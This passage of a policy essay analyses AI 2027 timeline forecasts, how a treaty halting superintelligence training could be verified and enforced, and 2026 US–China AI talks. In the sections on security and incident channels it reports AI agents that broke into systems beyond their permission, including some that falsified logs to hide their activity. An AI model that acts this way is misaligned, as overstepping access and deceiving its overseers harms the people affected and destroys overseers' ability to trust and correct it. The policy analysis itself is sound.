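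The AI 2027 team accepted the criticism of the graph and apologised. They dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and agreed that they should perhaps remove a benchmark of AI research tasks from another version of the model. But they kept the accelerating curve. They reason that an AI better than the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling could never reach.

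A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog later answered that chess programs beat every grandmaster but still can't solve infinitely hard puzzles. On this view, the horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate long after AI had overtaken people. Kokotajlo called that position reasonable, provided the forecaster also accepts that a shorter horizon is enough for an automated coder.

titotal's main point still seems right. Lifland told AXRP that he set the shape of the curve largely from his own sense of how much harder longer tasks are, with some weight on fitting past data, and he called this one of the method's two biggest limitations. He has since become more confident in acceleration, and now gives it a weight of about 90%.

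### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI 2027 also made predictions that people could check within months. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario had a test score rising by 20 points over a period and the actual score rose by 13, the pace for that prediction would be 65%.

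The comparison covered 15 numerical predictions from AI 2027, seven of them about compute. Results were averaged within each category before the categories were combined, so that compute would not dominate. This put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months of progress it predicted between publication and January 2027 would take 32 months, so its decisive year would start in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 was more realistic because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

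Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well. It described AI agents as unreliable but useful enough for companies to pay for, with coding agents improving fastest. Its clearest mistake was to overstate the leading company's lead. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it in the story, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap at zero to two months.

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% in August. The group also stopped counting some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, which may explain part of the increase.

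### Later, then earlier again

The table gives the authors' median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the authors reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
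| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland revised his forecast in July 2025, after corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He and his co-authors published a new model on 31 December, and its results contributed to his later dates.

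The forecasts reversed direction in the spring, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

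In August the dates moved slightly earlier, and the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

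This method has a less disputed endpoint, but its starting point is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up factor of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo treats a METR study's figure of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible, which would push the date back to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They said they had tried to do so without first looking at the results, but that their existing views might still have influenced their choices.

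The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

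### What changed their minds in November

The main reason was METR's report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR published it on 5 November after an 11-week investigation, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, though humans still directed the research.

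Lifland and colleagues conclude that reality is five months ahead of the scenario, as measured by the part of the acceleration due to AI. In August, the speed-up of AI research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. METR's wider range for the overall acceleration, which allows for other uncertainties, is a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.6, so the five-month lead is far from certain.

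The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

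In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

The best evidence against such a short timeline comes from ordinary work inside the companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. OpenAI's 46% success rate in October on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on that work, whereas METR had already measured 14 hours on its own tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implies.

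Both findings could be right. An AI that fails at half of its afternoon-long assignments can still speed up a laboratory if its work is easy to check and it can run a thousand experiments. But an automated researcher also has to handle messy work that is hard to check and can't be settled by running many experiments, so the slower growth in OpenAI's figures is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

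Other experts have moved in the same direction without agreeing on a date. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

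In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, gave about 20%. His median forecast for the automation of all work is 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes a crucial part of the difference between Lifland and Mechanize to how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so better scores alone are unlikely to settle the argument.

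Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI more than two years later in 2025, then reversed most of that change in 2026. Such swings are hard to avoid when AI progress speeds up further progress, because a small error in estimating the current pace becomes a large error in the predicted date. The November forecast could move just as far after the next report.

### The geopolitical predictions

Most reviews of AI 2027 check its technical predictions and leave out the politics, which matter more for the argument about racing.

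In AI 2027, **China centralises its AI research** in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that this had probably not happened, because the group would have heard about it. Chinese developers still compete with one another. Even without the merger, the scenario's estimate that China would be about six months behind was close to the AI Futures Project's current estimate of about seven months.

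The forecast of **compute shares** is partly right. AI 2027 forecast that American companies would have 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, and Epoch AI estimated that five of them already owned slightly more than that at the end of 2025. The forecast for China, 12% in mid-2026, looks too high, since Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was just over 5%. The scenario also implies that China had about two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate. Smuggled and rented chips would narrow the difference, and the AI Futures Project still considers 12% reasonable, though it says it doesn't have a good sense of the total.

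**The theft of model weights** happens in February 2027 in the scenario, and no theft of a leading American model by China is publicly known. However, AI 2027 was too optimistic in predicting that the leading company would be safe from criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by now. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level of security, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in is an example.

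**Government involvement** has differed from the scenario, in which officials work closely with a single company and keep much of that work secret. In September 2026 the White House instead had all the major developers sign a joint accord that it called "morally binding", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. The accord also allowed them to agree on safety standards together. Security clearances for staff and the seizure of rivals' computers don't occur until 2027 in the scenario, so it is too early to grade them.

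The companies have also behaved differently from those in AI 2027, where only the trailing developers ask for regulation. In September, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic's call for a slowdown.

**Public protest** is far below the forecast. AI 2027 depicts 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, while the July march in San Francisco drew at most about 400. The AI Futures Project calls public attention its biggest predictive error because the survey it tracks shows no increase, though it suspects the survey is a poor measure. Few Americans seem to care enough to march, so a real committee might face less public pressure than the one that votes on Agent-4 in the scenario.

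### Does the argument about racing depend on the date?

Governments' options depend heavily on when AI takes over AI research. If it happens in mid-2027, the United States and China would have to slow down before they had the equipment to check on each other properly. If it happens in 2035, they would have time to build, test and argue about that equipment. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards, which makes sense only if time is very short.

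The date also affects how close China is to the United States. In 2027, China would enter the decisive stage with a small fraction of America's compute. Chinese chip production is growing quickly from a low base, so by 2035 the two countries could be much closer, and the United States could find it harder to use its lead to slow down for safety. A later date would also mean that different leaders decide whether to slow down. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and nobody knows whether his successor would be more willing to do so.

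The choice over Agent-4 could arise in any year. The rival's potential gain during the months an investigation takes matters more than the date, and it depends on how fast AI is progressing at that point. The date is still indirect evidence of that speed. If Lifland is right that an early start makes a fast finish more likely, the November revision strengthens the argument, because a three-month delay would give up more progress.

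## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

A government that wanted a halt would still need to know that its rival had stopped. Roussel and colleagues worked out when pausing would be in a country's own interest, but they acknowledge that even in those cases a lack of verification could prevent a moratorium. Opponents of a halt often treat this problem as decisive, because a training run is a computation inside a building and is hard to observe from outside.

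*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that countries use their declared AI chips as they claim, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock. Checking declared chips is mostly an engineering problem, while finding hidden ones is mostly intelligence work.

### The draft agreement

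*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the full text of a proposed treaty, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The halt it proposes could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and each hold a veto on its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

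The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval for the run from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft lets companies keep running existing models but not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used about 100 times the training limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

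| What the draft limits | What countries declare | What inspectors examine | A typical violation | How ready the technique is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Code, data and planned FLOP for each run above 10^22 | The code, against a list of approved methods | A run that uses more compute than reported | People can review code now, but can't yet prove which code ran |
| Existing chips | Every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, within 120 days | Sites, sales records and serial numbers | A cluster missing from the register | Good for large sites, doubtful for small ones |
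| New chips | Production and every transfer | Factories and deliveries | Chips that never reach a declared site | Feasible, because there are few factories |
| Chip use | The work each data centre does | Power, network traffic and samples of the work | Training disguised as ordinary use | Early prototypes at best |
| Research | Work close to the banned topics | Researchers, through interviews and resident auditors | A secret team improving training methods | Familiar methods of uncertain reliability |

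Tracking new chips looks like the easiest part, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. China's growing chip industry is the main exception. AI 2040 also relies on tracking. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares AI 2040's rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies must register with the US government and accept inspections.

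### How many chips it takes to break the limit

Suppose a country hides 1,000 H100s. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they perform about 10^15 operations a second each, or 10^18 together. They reach the limit after

10^24 / 10^18 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sites, along with the time each would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025. The judgements about visibility come from Scher and colleagues.

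| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Power for the chips | How easily others could find the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 70 MW | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 7 MW | Probably, by intelligence agencies |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 0.7 MW | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 0.07 MW | With great difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 0.01 MW | No need, since the draft allows it |

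A site with 100,000 chips needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much electricity as several hundred American homes and would fit in part of a warehouse. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, so even their full set of checks might miss the smaller site.

Such a site would violate the treaty in less than two weeks, but it would need three years to match the largest training runs of 2025. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find the site before it catches up with the models that companies already had. But a country could train one model across many small linked sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

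### Checking what the chips are doing

Because the draft lets data centres run existing models, inspectors must be able to distinguish that work from training. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could measure that traffic, or require network connections too slow for large-scale training.

A stronger check, which combines proposals from both the Oxford and RAND reports, would work roughly like this:

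1. Devices on the data centre's network record a short fingerprint of the data that passes between chips. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but altered data would no longer match it.
2. The operator declares what work the chips did.
3. Inspectors pick a random sample of that work. The operator releases the real code and data for it inside a neutral data centre, which both countries have inspected and secured.
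4. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, repeat the work and report only whether it followed the rules.

Inspectors can catch forbidden training by repeating a small random sample of an operator's declared computing work. If an operator hides forbidden training in 500 pieces of work and inspectors repeat a random 1% of all pieces, the chance that they miss every forbidden one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. An operator could evade this check by leaving the training out of the records, so inspectors would also compare the declared work with the electricity the chips used. If the electricity use implies 100 hours of work and the operator declares 80, the operator would have to explain the other 20.

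Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to design, build and install. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one such design, which fits existing hardware and doesn't require chips that both countries trust. New security features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could bypass either kind of safeguard until researchers solve a list of open problems.

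A full shutdown is much easier to check than a partial one, because an idle data centre uses very little power. Under the draft, operators must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that without better tools, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it. Governments that act soon may therefore have to choose between a crude halt, which would also take useful AI services away from customers, and no reliable agreement.

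Inspections could also expose secrets. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would have to trust the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and believe that its rival wouldn't use inspections to spy. He adds that, by AI 2040's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring is either behind schedule or not started. The neutral data centre is an attempt to solve the secrecy problem. The draft also, understandably, allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive military sites, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

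### Hidden chips and secret projects

AI 2040 estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the rest would still be a lot of computing power. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is about 15,000. Linked together, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours and 10^26 in about 77 days.

AI 2040 can tolerate a small secret project better than a halt can, because its plan has companies improving AI in monitored data centres for years, which keeps the secret project behind. Under a halt, other developers stop advancing, so a hidden project could overtake them given enough time. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of missing chips as well as their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range that shows how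 uncertain the starting count would be.

Search teams could look for a secret government site by following sales records, questioning the technicians who build data centres, and visiting aluminium smelters, whose power use could disguise such a site. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If 200 people work on a project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 carefully chosen loyalists who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting it, that falls to 2%.

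Under the draft's rule on surprise inspections, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. The rule has a serious weakness because the council decides by consensus and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on its spies.

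### Algorithms that need less compute

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which would make it 81 times lower after four years. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could then do in nine days what now takes them two years. A single breakthrough can also save years. The transformer cut the compute required about sevenfold.

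The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable, as well as work on better AI chips. Drug discovery and other specific applications remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could track many of them. But they admit a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely new approach.

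AI has widened this gap since the draft was written in August 2025. The draft treated letting companies run existing models as fairly safe, because those models did not seem clearly good enough at research to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's report of November 2026 makes that doubtful, because it attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's role in research. Inspectors would now have to find out what the models are working on, which is much harder than noticing a training run. Interviewing researchers would achieve little if copies of a model were doing the research.

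### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor certain former missile factories without needing to go inside, by watching the gates, weighing the lorries that came out and x-raying some of them.

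The United States and the Soviet Union left underground nuclear tests out of their 1963 test ban because those tests were hard to detect. A 1974 treaty then capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the largest data centres and extend to smaller ones as inspectors got better at finding them.

A nuclear treaty can survive some cheating. The START treaty of 1991 let the United States and the Soviet Union keep 6,000 warheads each, so hiding another 20 would hardly have changed the balance. A single hidden superintelligence might be decisive. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Many people still consider that treaty a success, but four exceptions to a ban on superintelligence could be disastrous.

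AI is also harder to monitor and control than missiles, which have few peaceful uses. A chip that serves a hospital can later be used to train a banned model, and a copy of a model's weights stored elsewhere survives if the data centre it came from is destroyed.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of three kinds of nuclear agreement, concludes with some optimism that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly, but three years later they have neither. The conclusion also applies mainly to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, so algorithms that need fewer chips could undermine it.

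### What would happen to a cheat

Under the draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand an inspection, impose closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. A site with 10,000 chips could pass the legal limit before the 36-hour deadline, but it would need four months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the process could stop a run that large if somebody noticed it early.

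Members would also refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. This should work well against a country that makes no chips, although the chips it already has would last for a few years. It is a weaker threat against China, which is building its own supply, or the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. If either cheated, the most credible penalty would be for the other to resume training.

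A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them unusable. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply.

The last resort is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of it will deter any attempt to dominate AI. Rivals might begin by spying on a project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues include a similar threat in their proposed treaty. A member could attack a forbidden project once other measures had failed, but would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the danger was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

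A country's promise not to retaliate against a strike on its territory is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. But unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and either might break its promise. Katzke and Futerman fear that attacks on data centres could grow into a major war.

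Supporters of the threat can reply that governments could attack each other's data centres even without a treaty, and that agreed rules make a surprise attack less likely. I find this convincing only where the evidence is clear, and often it wouldn't be. Suppose one in 50 suspicious sites is a secret project, and a surveillance method flags 90% of secret projects and 5% of innocent sites. Out of 1,000 suspicious sites, it would flag 18 secret projects and 49 innocent sites, so if a government bombed every flagged site, almost three quarters of its targets would be innocent.

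Sabotage depends on good verification as much as the rest of the treaty does. A cyberattack that slows a suspected project for a few weeks leaves time for an inspection, and it is a smaller mistake than an air strike if the suspicion proves wrong.

### Building the tools early

IFP does not recommend slowing AI down now. Its 2026 report makes 23 recommendations that IFP thinks would be worthwhile even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than many people fear. Several concern verification, a field with barely 50 people working in it worldwide, even by an optimistic count.

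IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to lead a consortium with industry. Researchers lack hardware to experiment on, since one rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would provide such clusters, fund prizes and build a pilot data centre to test whether all the parts work together at a reasonable cost. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop prototypes, much as it did for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

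Time may be the main difficulty. Harack and colleagues allow five years for the full system, so if work began now, it would be ready at the end of 2031. In their November 2026 update, Eli Lifland and his co-authors forecast an AI better than the best human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If they are right, governments would have to rely at first on resident inspectors, switched-off chips and their intelligence agencies. IFP also asks American agencies to start finding out where foreign competitors keep their chips and what they use them for. That work doesn't require a treaty, and it would make the first count of chips more reliable if a treaty were ever signed.

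### A test that could settle the argument

IFP has proposed a contest that would provide much better evidence than anyone has now. Each team would get a real cluster of less than one megawatt and agree with the others on a mock treaty. Teams would then win prizes for breaking the treaty without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. Such a cluster could hold roughly 1,000 H100s, the size at which the draft's estimates of visibility become uncertain.

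To persuade sceptics, a trial of the inspections would need cheats with the skills of a national intelligence agency, and the organisers would have to count false alarms as well as missed violations. If inspectors caught all 20 of 20 forbidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of similar attempts. The organisers could also test the research ban by asking some teams to use an existing model to find a cheaper training method while auditors tried to detect the work.

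A different exercise could test whether inspectors would find undeclared sites. The US government could have one agency hide 1,000 working chips in the country and another team search for them, using only the powers that foreign inspectors would have. China could do the same at home, and neither would need the other's permission. Hidden chips would take about three years to match the largest training runs of 2025, or about one year if algorithms had become three times as efficient. If the searchers usually found the chips within a few months, the argument that nobody could trust a halt would be much harder to make. If they usually failed, supporters of a halt would have to consider destroying most of the world's AI chips, because inspectors could not keep track of them.

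## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Over three summits in 2026, President Trump and President Xi set up regular talks about AI and promised a channel for warning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. In November they also discussed looser promises, which the two governments describe differently. Nothing they agreed that year limits how fast either country develops AI.

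Even this was more than the two countries had done before. Their officials had held only one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

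### The three summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the way home he said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The two governments can easily share that aim because it restricts neither of them. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

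Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials met in New York before the visit and discussed early warnings about AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After the summit, both governments announced the dialogue, the incident reporting channel and another round of talks by November. Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open the technology up to China.

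The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

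| Subject | What the American side has said | What the Chinese side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| Incident channel | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| The name "Super Intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI should remain under human control |
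| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | The two countries will cooperate more on AI |

The military promise is weaker than it sounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's account of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither government has defined what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do. Bessent's wording would arguably allow a commander to approve an attack in the morning and let software choose 200 targets in the afternoon.

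The White House's name for the talks, the "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", could also cause trouble. "Super intelligence" has more than one meaning, and the two governments will have to specify which one they intend if they ever write down a limit on it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem after the May summit, when both governments promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

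The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. No results from it have been widely reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a design, but experts interviewed by VOA, the American state broadcaster, described the parts it would need. Put in order, they look like this:

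1. A company finds that its AI has caused a serious incident and reports it to its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need rules that require such reports.
2. Technical staff decide whether the incident passes a threshold that the two governments have agreed on. Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an AI agent to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.
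3. The staff alert their counterparts in the other country. They could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new agencies.
4. If the incident touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the matter goes quickly to the two leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommends.

If an American company's AI agent broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing might mistake it for an attack and retaliate unless Washington called to explain. Chinese engineers could also learn from the call which accounts the agent was using and shut it out while the company stopped it.

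The reporting rules are probably the hardest part to get right. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and that Australia's government did not hear about it until September. A hotline between Washington and Beijing can't help until one of the governments knows about an incident, and the company responsible may not know either. VOA cites a Reuters report that the nearly 700 agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

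A low alert threshold will produce so many alerts that an urgent one could get lost, and each alert will reveal something to a rival about a company's unreleased models. But if the threshold is high, the two governments may not report the small incidents that would have taught them most. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

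An alert also has to be believable. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could call it an accident, so the sender would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of what it did. Companies will not want to give this evidence to a foreign government. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

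The record of military hotlines gives some reason for doubt. Beijing suspended one in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have since made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A channel that closes when relations are bad would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous. The two militaries did hold the first meeting of a new group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November.

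### The accord with American companies

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It followed an August arrangement under which the government could review frontier models. Both were voluntary, and the public could not read the terms of the August arrangement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

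The accord is not an agreement with China. It covers only American companies, and even they face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will start work before the standards exist, and a company can meet the December audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

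This could still help with China. The incident channel depends on someone noticing incidents that a company's managers have missed or would rather keep quiet, and auditors inside the company are well placed to do so. But the government would have to require them to report what they find. China would need an equivalent arrangement, since the channel would not last long if only the United States reported incidents.

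### Would China accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so America should offer a mutual deal and be prepared to throttle China to encourage it to accept. Throttling presumably means deliberately slowing Chinese AI, mainly by cutting off chips. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that America would stop throttling China in exchange for China agreeing to pace its development.

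This answers the Chinese objection to a slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place. It also gives Washington something to bargain with. Whether the threat would work depends partly on how each country rates its chances in a race.

Suppose winning safely is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. A deal avoids the disaster and divides the prize. America thinks it would win a race 90% of the time, while China thinks its own chance is 40%. They can't both be right, but rivals often overrate themselves. If both see a 10% risk of disaster, racing is worth

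0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to America and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to China.

Together they want 1.17, and there is only 1 to share, so no deal can satisfy both.

If throttling convinces China that its chance of winning is only 15%, racing is worth about 0.14 to China, and a deal becomes possible. But America still wants at least 0.81, which leaves China with at most 0.19, a share that looks a lot like second place. America would prefer an equal split only if it put the risk of disaster above 44%, the point at which 0.9 × (1 − risk) falls below 0.5.

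So the threat could get China to negotiate without making America offer parity. In this example, the main obstacle is how safe Washington thinks racing is. Forecasters put the US lead at seven or eight months, but Trump believes it is a year or two, so he will see even less reason to share.

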